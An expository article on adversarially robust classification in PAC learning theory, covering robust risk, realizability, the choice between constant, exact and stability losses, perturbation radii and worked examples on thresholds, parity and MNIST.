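# Zero robust risk and realizability in adversarially robust classification

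## Robust loss, robust risk and realizability

Adversarially robust classification is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers whose labels stay correct when someone deliberately alters the input. A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every input, such as "normal" or "abnormal" to a medical scan. In ordinary classification, we count how often the label is wrong on unaltered inputs. In the robust version, an adversary may replace the input with any point from a stated set, usually a set of nearby points, and the classifier counts as correct only if it gives the right label to every point in the set. Its robust risk is the probability that it fails this test on a random input. A problem is robustly realizable when the family of classifiers under consideration contains one with zero robust risk, or contains classifiers with robust risk arbitrarily close to zero.

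Researchers have studied attacks on learned classifiers for more than twenty years, but the subject drew wide attention only after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and separately Battista Biggio and colleagues, showed that small deliberate changes to an input could make a trained classifier give the wrong label. In two well-known cases mentioned in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023), noise too faint to see fools image recognition, and small stickers on traffic signs fool self-driving cars. Attackers went on to break many of the proposed defences (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*). In 2018 Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal, among others, began to study robustness to such attacks within the theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the standard mathematical account of learning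 from examples. A year later, *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) considered arbitrary sets of perturbations, as most of the theory has done since.

### Perturbation sets, loss and risk

An input x is a list of n numbers, and its label y is either positive or negative. The learner sees labelled examples (x, y) drawn from a data distribution D, but does not know D. The hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers the learner competes with, such as all linear classifiers or all neural networks of a given architecture. The perturbation set U(x) is the set of points the adversary may move x to.

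In most applications U(x) is a norm ball, which contains every point z whose distance from x, in a stated norm, is at most a radius r. For images the usual choice is the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change in any single coordinate. A common radius is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so each may go up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. These changes look small, but the ball contains a huge number of images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can take 17 settings, the ball contains about 10^3780 images, too many to check a classifier on one by one.

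Montasser and colleagues require only that U(x) be nonempty, so the same theory covers rotations of an image or a finite list of stickers. Letting U(x) contain x as well is convenient, since an adversary can always leave the input unchanged.

The robust loss of a classifier h on a labelled input (x, y) is

ℓ(h; x, y) = 1 if h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise.

This loss demands one constant label, y, across the whole perturbation set. Other definitions exist: *On the Hardness of Robust Classification (2019)*, for example, also uses a risk that requires the classifier to be exact at every point of the ball. The robust risk is the expected loss on a random labelled input, which for a loss of 0 or 1 is simply a probability:

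R(h) = P[ h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) ], with (x, y) drawn from D.

For a sample (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ) the empirical robust risk is the fraction of examples on which the loss is 1:

R̂(h) = (1/m) · [ ℓ(h; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(h; xₘ, yₘ) ].

If U(x) contains only x, both quantities reduce to the ordinary error rates. When R(h) = 0, h can still fail, but only on a set of inputs with probability zero.

A classifier h incurs robust loss on an input x if it mislabels x, or if it labels x correctly but gives another point of the perturbation set U(x) a different label. The margin region of h is the set of inputs whose perturbation set contains a point that h labels differently from the input. Robust risk is therefore the probability that a random labelled input lies in the error region of h, the margin region, or both, as in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations (2020)*.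 So robust risk is never below ordinary risk, and it is zero exactly when both regions have probability zero. The margin region does not depend on the true labels, so unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate its probability.

### Four points on a line

As an example, suppose a distribution assigns probability 1/4 to each of four inputs, with 0 and 0.4 labeled negative and 1.0 and 1.3 labeled positive. The hypothesis class consists of threshold classifiers, which label an input positive if it is at least some threshold t and negative otherwise. The adversary may move an input by at most r = 0.2, so the four perturbation sets are [−0.2, 0.2], [0.2, 0.6], [0.8, 1.2] and [1.1, 1.5].

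The threshold t = 0.9 makes no ordinary errors, since both negatives lie below it and both positives above. But the adversary can move the positive input 1.0 down to 0.8, which this classifier labels negative. The other three inputs are still classified correctly, because the higher negative, 0.4, can rise only to 0.6, and the positive 1.3 can fall only to 1.1. The robust risk is therefore 1/4. With t = 0.7 the robust risk is zero, because the adversary can't move a negative above 0.6 or a positive below 0.8.

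| Threshold t | Ordinary risk | Robust risk at r = 0.2 | Inputs with robust loss 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1/4 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1.0 and 1.3 |

Every threshold above 0.4 and up to 1.0 has zero ordinary risk. Only thresholds above 0.6 and up to 0.8 have zero robust risk, so the adversary narrows the range by 0.2 at each end. These figures are risks only because the four points are assumed to be the whole distribution. If they were a sample from a larger population, the same arithmetic would give the empirical robust risk, and t = 0.7 could still fail on inputs outside the sample.

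### Ordinary and robust realizability

Ordinary realizability means that the class contains a classifier with zero ordinary error, or classifiers with arbitrarily small ordinary error. Robust realizability is the stronger condition that the same holds for robust risk. If the hypothesis class in the example is reduced to the two thresholds t = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the problem is ordinarily realizable because both label all four inputs correctly. It is not robustly realizable at r = 0.2 because both have robust risk 1/4, and more data from the same distribution would not change that.

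A second difference, which is easier to overlook, is that a classifier can have positive robust risk on labels it generated itself. In the ordinary theory, a classifier h has zero risk on any distribution of inputs labelled by h. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise (2026)* builds this into its definition, calling learning realizable whenever the hypothesis class contains every function that might have produced the labels. That convention does not carry over to robust risk. Suppose that inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, that the true label is positive from 0.5 upwards, and that r = 0.1. The threshold at 0.5 generated the labels, but it incurs robust loss on every input from 0.4 up to 0.6, so its robust risk is 0.2, and no other threshold has a lower one.

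Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2023) meet this obstacle in *Realizable Learning is All You Need* when they extend a general reduction between learning problems to the robust case. They remove the margin region of h by restricting the distribution to inputs where h has zero robust loss with respect to its own labels. In the uniform example, this removes the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 and leaves a robustly realizable problem.

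### What a learner can promise

Realizability depends on the distribution, the perturbation set and the class, but a learner sees only a sample. A class is PAC learnable if there is a learning rule such that, for any tolerances ε and δ, a single number m works for every realizable distribution: given m examples from the distribution, the rule returns a classifier with risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the chance of drawing a sample that leads to a risk above 5% is at most 1%. Montasser and colleagues define robust PAC learning by replacing risk with robust risk and realizable distributions with robustly realizable ones. Even under realizability, the learned classifier's robust risk is only guaranteed to be at most ε, so it may be above zero. The agnostic variant drops the assumption of realizability and requires a robust risk within ε of the best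 that the class allows.

The number of examples needed for learning depends on how rich the class is. Richness is usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Threshold classifiers have d = 1 because they can give a single point either label, but they can never label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. In ordinary learning, a class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite. Finite d also suffices for robust learning, though the learner must sometimes output a classifier from outside the class.

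### Three claims about zero

Somebody who asserts that zero robust risk is possible may mean any of three things.

The weakest condition is that some function has zero robust risk. Whether it holds depends on the distribution and the perturbation sets, not on the hypothesis class. It fails in the four-point example if r rises to 0.3, because the adversary can then move both the negative input 0.4 and the positive input 1.0 to 0.7. Any function gives 0.7 only one label, so it errs on at least one of the two inputs and has robust risk of at least 1/4. In general, whether a function with zero robust risk exists depends on the distance between the classes.

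A stronger claim is that some member of the hypothesis class has zero robust risk. With r = 0.2 and the two-threshold class {0.5, 0.9}, the weaker claim holds because the function with t = 0.7 has zero robust risk, but the stronger claim fails because neither function in the class does.

The remaining claim is that the infimum of the robust risk over the class is zero. The infimum of a set of numbers is its greatest lower bound, which need not belong to the set: the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on have infimum 0, and none of them is 0. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, give an example for ordinary risk that needs only a small change here. Let the inputs be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, …, let input j have probability 1/(j(j + 1)), and let every true label be negative. The probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and the probability of drawing k or more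 is

[1/k − 1/(k + 1)] + [1/(k + 1) − 1/(k + 2)] + … = 1/k.

Let the class contain one threshold classifier for each whole number k, which predicts "positive" from k upwards, and let r = 0.2. The adversary cannot push the input k − 1 as far as k, so the k-th classifier fails only on the inputs k, k + 1, …, and its robust risk is 1/k. The infimum over the class is zero, but no member attains it, because every threshold has some inputs above it. The classifier that always predicts "negative" has zero robust risk, but it is not in the class.

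The robust risks of a sequence of classifiers need not shrink to zero when their ordinary risks do. For example, if the inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, all labels are negative, and the k-th classifier answers "positive" only between 0 and 1/k, then its ordinary risk is 1/k. At r = 0.2, the adversary can move any input up to 1/k + 0.2 into the interval where the classifier answers "positive", so the robust risk is 1/k + 0.2 for k of 2 or more. The infimum of the robust risk over the class of these classifiers is therefore 0.2, although the infimum of the ordinary risk is zero.

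If the infimum of the robust risk over the class is zero, then some function, possibly outside the class, has zero robust risk. The class then contains a sequence h₁, h₂, … in which hₖ has robust risk at most 2^(−k). These bounds have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one, only finitely many hₖ incur robust loss on a random labelled input (x, y). Let f(z) be positive if all but finitely many hₖ label z positive, and negative otherwise. For almost every (x, y), all the hₖ from some point on label every point of U(x) as y, so f does too and has zero robust risk. Attaining zero in the class implies an infimum of zero, which in turn implies that some function has zero robust risk, but neither implication reverses.

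A finite sample is not enough to determine whether a class contains a classifier with zero robust risk or only classifiers whose robust risk is arbitrarily close to zero. In the whole-number example, the k-th classifier fails somewhere on a sample of m inputs with probability at most m/k. This bound tends to zero as k grows, so with probability one some member of the class has zero empirical robust risk. For example, if the largest input in the sample is 49, the threshold at 50 has zero empirical robust risk, although its true robust risk is 1/50. Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), which chooses a member with the lowest empirical robust risk, therefore reaches zero on the sample in both cases. The classifier has to change as the sample grows unless some member has zero true robust risk, in which case that member fits a sample of any size with probability one.

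Authors differ over which condition they call realizable. Montasser and colleagues required a member of the class with robust risk exactly zero, and so did *Adversarially Robust Learning (2022)*. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, required only that the infimum of the ordinary risk over the class be zero, and Hanneke and Shaeiri use the same condition for robust risk. The infimum is the better choice for a learning theorem, since it admits more distributions and does not seem to make the proofs harder. Hopkins and colleagues assume for simplicity that the optimum is attained, and remark that they could drop this assumption with essentially no changes. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, also defines realizability by the infimum, but at one step of the proof picks a member of the class with exactly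 zero robust risk, which may not exist. The slip is harmless because that step uses the classifier only to get the label y from the input x, and the function f constructed above does this equally well. The distinction does matter for a claim about one particular trained classifier, because the infimum over its class can be zero even if every classifier in the class has positive robust risk.

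## Choosing what the loss requires inside the ball

The robust loss defined above requires the label of the original input at every point of the ball. Other authors use different requirements. Suppose someone adds a few strokes to a handwritten 3 until people read it as an 8. The right answer could be 3, because the writer wrote a 3, or 8, because the image now shows an 8. Some authors require only that the classifier's answer stay the same, whether or not it is correct. Zero robust risk may be attainable under one of these requirements but not another, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) remarks that papers often leave the definition implicit.

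### Three requirements

Let c be the true function, which gives the correct label of every point the adversary can produce, including points that never occur as data. The data carry the labels y = c(x). For a classifier h, the three risks are:

- constant in the ball: R_C(h) = P[ h(z) ≠ c(x) for some z in U(x) ]
- exact in the ball: R_E(h) = P[ h(z) ≠ c(z) for some z in U(x) ]
- stability: R_S(h) = P[ h(z) ≠ h(x) for some z in U(x) ]

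The names of these losses vary between papers, so it is safer to go by the formula. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls them corrupted-instance, error-region and prediction-change risk. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) uses "stability loss" for the loss called constant-in-the-ball here.

If R_C(h) = 0, then h labels almost every input correctly and keeps that label throughout the ball around it. Evaluating the loss on an example requires only the label y and access to h, although searching the ball may be hard. The definition also works when no true function exists and the data are a distribution over pairs (x, y), for instance when two doctors label the same scan differently.

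If R_E(h) = 0, then h agrees with c at every point the adversary can reach from almost every input. Checking this requires knowing c at points that nobody has labelled. If the inputs are 20-bit strings and the adversary can flip up to three bits, each example needs 1,351 labels. For real-valued inputs, the ball contains infinitely many points, and no finite number of labels is enough without further assumptions about c and h.

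R_S(h) is the probability of the margin region, so it can be estimated without labels. If it is zero, h is constant on almost every ball, but its predictions may be wrong. Any constant classifier meets this requirement, and with ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) sets the requirement aside for this reason. Others keep it and require accuracy separately. In *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, Lange and Vasilyan (2025) give an algorithm that competes with the best linear classifier while keeping R_S, which they call the boundary volume, on the order of r plus the error tolerance. As Balcan and colleagues point out, many certified-robustness methods guarantee only that a prediction will not change, so their certificates do not show that the prediction is correct.

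The earlier example of inputs spread uniformly between 0 and 1, with true label positive from 0.5 upwards and r = 0.1, gives these values:

| Classifier | Ordinary risk | R_C | R_E | R_S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5 (the true function) | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Threshold 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Always negative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |

Of the three risks, only R_E singles out the true function. R_C is the same for both thresholds, and R_S is lowest for the classifier that ignores its input.

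### Parity: a true function with risk 1

The gap between R_C and R_E can reach 1, its maximum. A parity function on bit strings has a set of relevant positions, and it labels a string 1 if the number of ones in those positions is odd and 0 otherwise. Suppose positions 1 and 2 are relevant and the adversary can flip one bit. The string 101 has label 1, but flipping its second bit gives 111, which has label 0. Flipping a relevant bit changes the label of any string, so under any distribution the true function has R_C = 1 against itself, as *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* notes, while its R_E is 0.

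Gourdeau (2023) observes in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* that when all strings are equally likely, a constant classifier has R_C = 1/2, which is lower than the true function's R_C. No classifier does better. Each string can be paired with the one that differs from it only in the first relevant bit. The two have opposite labels and each lies in the other's ball, so h can avoid the constant loss on at most one of them.

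Parity is an extreme case, but Gourdeau proves that the same ordering holds for monotone conjunctions, which are positive only when all of k chosen bits are 1. With k = 3 and one flip, the true function incurs constant loss on the 1/8 of strings whose chosen bits are all 1 and on the 3/8 with exactly one 0 among them. Its R_C is therefore 1/2, while the classifier that always outputs "negative" has an R_C of 1/8.

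### When the constant and exact losses agree

Suppose that c is constant on the ball of almost every input, an assumption Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity". For such an input x, c(z) = c(x) at every z in U(x), so the conditions h(z) ≠ c(x) and h(z) ≠ c(z) are equivalent. The two losses are then equal on almost every input, so R_C(h) = R_E(h) for every h. If h is also correct on almost every unaltered input, meaning h(x) = c(x), then R_S(h) has the same value.

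Let β be the probability that c is not constant on U(x), which is the same as R_C(c). The losses can differ only on those inputs, so R_C(h) and R_E(h) differ by at most β. There is also a lower bound on their sum. If c is not constant on U(x), some z in the ball has c(z) ≠ c(x). Whatever label h gives to z, it differs from c(x) or from c(z), so at least one of the losses is 1. Hence

R_C(h) + R_E(h) ≥ β for every classifier h.

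When β is positive, no classifier can have zero risk in both senses.

Robust realizability in the constant sense does not make β zero. In the four-point example with r = 0.2, the threshold 0.7 has R_C = 0. Suppose the true function is the threshold 0.5, which gives the four inputs the same labels. The adversary can move the input 0.4 to 0.55, where the true label is positive but the threshold 0.7 predicts negative, so R_E is 1/4. The data do not determine the true label at 0.55.

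### The case for the exact loss, and its cost

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* argues for the exact loss on the ground that an adversary should succeed by making the classifier differ from the truth, not by changing the truth. Under this loss the true function always has zero risk. As the radius grows to cover the whole input space, zero exact risk requires the true function itself, whereas zero constant risk requires a constant one. (This already happens at smaller radii if the balls around the data join into one connected region.)

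Diochnos and colleagues reach the same preference with a different argument. Suppose h is a conjunction of 20 bits, the true function is a conjunction of 2 bits, and strings are uniformly random. The adversary must flip about ten bits on average to change h's answer, so h looks robust if we measure only its stability. But three flips on average are enough to make h wrong, because turning at most two bits to 1 makes the true label positive while h usually still answers "negative".

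The cost is that a sample may not reveal enough about the true function, however large it is. A dictator function copies one bit of the input. Let c₁ copy bit 1 and c₂ copy bit 2, and suppose that these two bits are equal in every string the distribution produces. The two functions then give identical labels on every sample, and each has zero ordinary risk whichever of them is true. Now let the adversary flip bit 1 of an input x. At the resulting point z the functions disagree, so any h is wrong at z about one of them. Writing R_E(h; c) for the exact risk when c is true, we have for every h

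R_E(h; c₁) + R_E(h; c₂) ≥ 1.

If a fair coin decides which function is true, the sample carries no information about the coin, and the learner's expected exact risk is at least 1/2. A learner that achieved risk of at most 0.1 with probability at least 0.9 would have expected risk of at most 0.2, so no such learner exists.

*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* extends this to a theorem. Against an adversary who flips a single bit, a class of functions on bit strings is efficiently learnable for all distributions only if it is trivial. "Efficiently learnable" means learnable from a number of examples polynomial in the length of the strings. A trivial class has at most two functions for each length, and if there are two, they differ on every string, so one example is enough to tell which is true.

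A non-trivial class contains two functions that agree on some string and disagree on another. If we turn the first string into the second by flipping one bit at a time, we must reach a string z where the functions agree and a neighbour z′ where they disagree. If the distribution always produces z, every example has the label that both functions give z. Any h disagrees with one of the functions at z′, so its exact risk against that function is 1. The published proof avoids the possible objection that a distribution on a single string is too artificial. It gives every string positive probability, but makes departures from z in the relevant bits so rare that a sample of polynomial size has a fixed positive chance of containing none.

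Assumptions about the distribution help only up to a point. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) shows that even under the uniform distribution, learning monotone conjunctions takes a number of examples exponential in r, the number of bits the adversary may flip. Take two conjunctions of 2r bits each, with no bits in common. At r = 10, a random string satisfies a given one of them with probability 2^(−20), about one in a million, so a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly be all negative whichever conjunction is the target. But on about half of all strings, ten flips can satisfy one conjunction and leave the other unsatisfied. The paper also proves that decision lists with conditions of bounded length are efficiently learnable when neighbouring strings have similar probabilities and the adversary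 flips at most log n of the n bits.

Another approach is to give the learner more information. In *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2022) let the learner ask whether its classifier matches the true labels throughout a ball around a training example, and receive a counterexample if it doesn't. When the query radius equals the adversary's, the learner can reach zero exact loss on the sample and learn without assumptions on the distribution. If the query radius is any smaller, learning remains impossible for a wide variety of classes. It is unclear who could answer these queries in practice, since doing so requires the true label of every point in the ball.

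### The case for the constant loss

Under the constant loss, a labelled example (x, y) fixes the required label at every point of the ball, whereas under the exact loss it fixes only the label of x. A learner under the constant loss can therefore add every point of the ball to its training set with the label y. Gourdeau identifies this as the reason why general learning results exist for the constant loss and not for the exact one. For a class of finite VC dimension, Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that, in the worst case over distributions and perturbation sets, robust learning under the constant loss takes no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. But this guarantee is relative to the best classifier in the class, whose risk can still be high, as with parity under the uniform distribution, where the lowest possible R_C is 1/2.

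The constant loss is also the right one when the aim is to recover the original input's label, as with a stop sign that has stickers on it. Suppose that the first three bits of every input are equal, that the label is their common value, and that the adversary flips one bit. A majority vote of the three bits never changes, so R_C = 0. If the true function copies bit 1, the adversary can flip that bit and change the true label without changing the vote, so R_E = 1. Which risk matters depends on what the bits represent. If they are three transmissions of one message, a flip is a transmission error and the majority vote still recovers the message. If bit 1 is a switch that controls a machine, and the other bits only happen to match it in the data, the majority vote is wrong whenever the adversary flips bit 1.

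Balcan and colleagues also describe two losses that restrict the adversary. The first counts only altered points that keep the original point's true label. Zero risk under either the constant or the exact loss implies zero risk under this weaker loss, but evaluating it again requires true labels at points outside the data. The second suits cases such as loan applications, where only applicants who deserve a refusal have a reason to alter their applications. It applies the constant loss to those applicants and the ordinary loss to everyone else, and it can be evaluated from a labelled sample.

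Gourdeau chooses between the constant and exact losses by looking at how much of the data lies near a true boundary. In CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, boats and dogs are far apart, so it is reasonable to require a constant label in the ball. But in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8.

### Choosing the norm and the radius

Under the constant loss, every point in the perturbation set has to share the label of x. If, for almost every input, r is smaller than the smallest change that alters the true label, then β is zero and the constant and exact losses agree. If r is larger, a classifier can have zero constant risk only by giving wrong answers at some points.

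Norms measure how much an image's pixels change, not how much its meaning changes. The ℓ₂ norm of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) shows a change of ℓ₂ size 19 that replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Requiring robustness within a radius of 19 therefore forces the classifier to label the pineapple a goldfinch, while a much smaller radius still allows imperceptible noise to cause errors.

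We are also unlikely to find a distance without this defect. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, from any input, every point with the same label is closer than every point with a different label. With an aligned distance and one example of each class, we could classify any input perfectly by finding the nearest example, so constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification problem.

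In practice, one can still look for a radius that is small enough. For CIFAR-10, the common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is well below the sizes that caused problems in work cited by Tramèr and colleagues, where changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers and changes of 32/255 could turn images of one class into another. Some defences had nonetheless aimed for robustness to changes of 32/255.

### When changes inside the ball alter the human label

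Two studies tested whether the radii commonly used on MNIST were too large by looking for invariance-based adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that people label differently from the original but the classifier labels the same. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) was the first, and the same five researchers extended it in the 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues.

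The method does not depend on any classifier. The researchers applied small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size to the training images of other digits, and found the resulting image closest to a test digit. They then changed the test digit's pixels to bring it closer to that image. In one variant they changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 of the 784 on average. In the other they let every pixel change by up to 0.3, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. The later study added a variant with a limit of 0.4, as well as 50 digits that one of the authors altered by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 images, half of them unaltered.

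People nearly always agreed on the unaltered digits. The later study reports how often the alterations gave a digit a new label in people's eyes, and how often two models then agreed with that new label:

| Automated alteration | New label for people | Undefended model agrees | Model trained for ℓ∞ radius 0.3 agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| All pixels, up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
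| All pixels, up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The alterations made by hand succeeded more often, giving people a new label in 26% of cases at 0.3 and 88% at 0.4.

Some of these figures are uncertain. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 and 14 successes out of 100, but its table gives 55% and 21%. For the few-pixel alterations, 48 fits the other counts, since people kept the old label on 34 of the 100 images and reached no consensus on 18. The comparison between models also rests on few images. At 0.3, a third of 21 images is seven. In the 2019 version, the undefended model scored 0% on the images altered by up to 0.3, no better than the robust ones. The claim that robust training makes this failure more common is therefore plausible but weakly supported at that radius.

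The result for a certified model is much firmer. Its developers had proved that, for at least 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could change its output from the correct original label. On the 100 automated alterations at 0.4, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched people's label 12% of the time. The certificate is valid, but it is also the reason for the failure, because a model that provably keeps its original label must be wrong when the alteration turns the digit into a different one.

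The inequality R_C + R_E ≥ β shows why zero R_C is then the wrong goal. If we treat people's labels as the truth, the 88% result suggests that β is at least about 0.88 at radius 0.4, since the author picked the 50 test digits at random. The certified model has R_C of at most 0.13, so its exact risk is at least about 0.75. Further training on the constant loss that brought R_C down to zero would raise this minimum to 0.88, because the model would misread more of the digits whose true label had changed.

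A smaller radius reduces the problem, but a single radius may not suit all inputs. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than other pairs, and *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) proposes a loss whose radius varies with the input.

The radius may be too large without the dataset showing it. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so the images halfway between a 3 and an 8 are missing, and a model can fit the data at a radius large enough to change the label a person would give. A simplified version of an example from Tramèr and colleagues shows an extreme case. Each input has two numbers, x₁ = ±1/2 and x₂ = ±1, and the sign of x₁ is the true label. In the collected data, x₂ always has the same sign as x₁. Suppose the adversary can change each number by up to 0.99. The classifier that reads the sign of x₂ never changes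 its answer, so R_C = 0. But the adversary can always reverse the sign of x₁, so R_E = 1. No sample from this distribution would expose the error, because the signs of x₁ and x₂ always match, so finding it requires someone to label altered inputs.

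## What zero risk implies about labels and the distance between classes

For a fixed loss and fixed perturbation sets, zero robust risk constrains the data as well as the classifier. The label must be a function of the input, inputs with overlapping balls must share a label, and in a normed space the two classes must be at least 2r apart. These constraints don't depend on the hypothesis class. They apply to every robustly realizable problem because, as shown earlier, each such problem admits some function with zero robust risk.

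### The error region and the margin region

Write E for the error region of h and M for its margin region. If U(x) always contains x, the robust risk is the probability that a labelled input lies in E, in M or in both:

R(h) = P[E ∪ M], and max(P[E], P[M]) ≤ R(h) ≤ P[E] + P[M].

In the four-point example with r = 0.2, the threshold 1.2 mislabels only the input 1.0, so P[E] = 1/4. The balls around 1.0 and 1.3 each contain points of both labels, so P[M] = 1/2. The robust risk is 1/2 rather than the sum, 3/4, because the input 1.0 lies in both E and M.

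This overlap means that P[E] and P[M] do not determine the robust risk. If both are 1/4, the robust risk can be anything from 1/4 to 1/2. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* shows that a learner who knows both probabilities exactly for every classifier in the class may still be unable to tell which has the lowest robust risk. This difficulty disappears when the robust risk is zero, because R(h) = 0 exactly when P[E] and P[M] are both 0.

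The condition P[E] = 0 means that y = h(x) with probability one. This rules out label noise, because the same input cannot occur with different labels except on a set of probability zero. If two doctors disagree about 4% of scans, and each of these scans is equally likely to carry either label, every classifier has an ordinary risk of at least 2% and a robust risk at least as high. The condition P[M] = 0 means that h is constant on the perturbation set of almost every input. Most of the results below use both conditions.

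### From almost every input to every point of the support

"Almost every input" means that the exceptions together have probability zero. If the distribution has finitely many inputs, each with positive probability, there are no exceptions. If it is continuous, every single input has probability zero, so a mistake at one point does not affect ordinary risk, but it can raise robust risk. Suppose the inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, all labels are negative, and h predicts "positive" only at 0.5. Its ordinary risk is zero, but at r = 0.1 the adversary can move every input between 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.5, so its robust risk is 0.2.

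The same effect lets us remove the word "almost" when the perturbation sets are open balls, meaning the points at distance less than r from the input. Let X₊ be the support of the positive inputs, which is the set of points x for which every ball around x has positive probability of containing a positive input. Define X₋ in the same way for the negative inputs. If R(h) = 0 for these perturbation sets, then h labels the whole open ball of radius r around every point of X₊ "positive" and the whole open ball of radius r around every point of X₋ "negative".

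To prove this, take x in X₊ and a point z at distance less than r from x. Let η = r − d(x, z), which is positive. The ball of radius η around x has positive probability of containing a positive input, and the inputs with robust loss 1 have probability zero, so this ball contains a positive input x′ with robust loss 0. By the triangle inequality,

d(x′, z) ≤ d(x′, x) + d(x, z) < η + d(x, z) = r.

So z lies in the perturbation set of x′, and h labels z positive. The argument for X₋ is the same.

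With closed balls, which also contain the points at distance exactly r, the robust risk can be zero even if the classifier is wrong at some of those points. Let half the inputs be negative and uniform between 0 and 0.4, and half positive and uniform between 0.8 and 1.2, with r = 0.2. The threshold 0.6 fails only on the input 0.4, which the adversary can move to exactly 0.6. This input has probability zero, so the robust risk is zero. Since a closed ball contains the open ball of the same radius, the result for open balls still applies to all points at distance less than r.

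Open balls also avoid a problem with measurability. Robust risk is a probability, so the set of inputs with robust loss 1 must be measurable, meaning that the distribution assigns it a probability. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, show that with closed balls this set may fall outside the Borel sets, the standard family of measurable sets, even if the classifier's positive region is a Borel set. They fix the definition by allowing a larger family of sets. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) points out that open balls don't need this fix, because the inputs from which the adversary can reach a region form a union of open balls, which is open and therefore measurable.

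### Labels along a chain of overlapping balls

Suppose two inputs x and x′ each have positive probability, and their perturbation sets U(x) and U(x′) share a point z. A classifier with zero robust risk must give z the labels of both x and x′, so the two labels are equal. If U(x′) also overlaps the perturbation set of a third input with positive probability, that input has the same label too, and so on along any chain of overlapping sets.

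Zero robust risk requires even distant inputs to have the same label if a chain of overlapping balls connects them. Let the inputs be 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, each with probability 1/5, and let r = 0.2. Neighbours are 0.3 apart, so their balls overlap, and all five inputs must have the same label for the robust risk to be zero, although the two ends are six radii apart. If the lowest input is labelled negative and the highest positive, some pair of neighbours has different labels. Every function fails on at least one input in that pair, so its robust risk is at least 1/5.

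If every string of 20 bits has positive probability and the adversary may flip one bit, then any two strings that differ in one or two bits have overlapping balls, so they must have the same label for the robust risk to be zero. We can get from any string to any other in at most ten steps by changing one or two bits at a time. Zero robust risk is therefore possible only if all 2^20 strings have the same label.

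*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* states that, for a continuous distribution, if the region covered by the balls is connected (a single piece), then zero risk requires a constant label. To prove this for open balls, let G₊ be the union of the balls around the points of X₊, and G₋ the union of the balls around the points of X₋. Both are open sets. If R(h) = 0, then h is positive on all of G₊ and negative on all of G₋, so the two sets are disjoint. A connected region cannot be the union of two disjoint nonempty open sets, so one of them is empty and h is constant on the region. With closed balls, we have to check that the open balls of the same radius cover a connected region. In the example with classes on [0, 0.4] and [0.8, 1.2], the closed balls cover the single interval [−0.2, 1.4], yet the threshold 0.6 has zero robust risk.

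This applies to the earlier example, where inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the true label is positive from 0.5 upwards. The balls cover one interval at every positive radius r, so no function has zero robust risk. At r = 0.1, the lowest possible robust risk is 0.2. We can pair each input x between 0.3 and 0.5 with the input x + 0.2. The adversary can move both to x + 0.1, so every function fails on at least one input of each pair, and its robust risk is at least 0.2. The threshold 0.5 achieves this value.

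Chains are also useful when few labels are available. If zero robust risk is known to be possible, one labelled input determines the label of every input connected to it by a chain.

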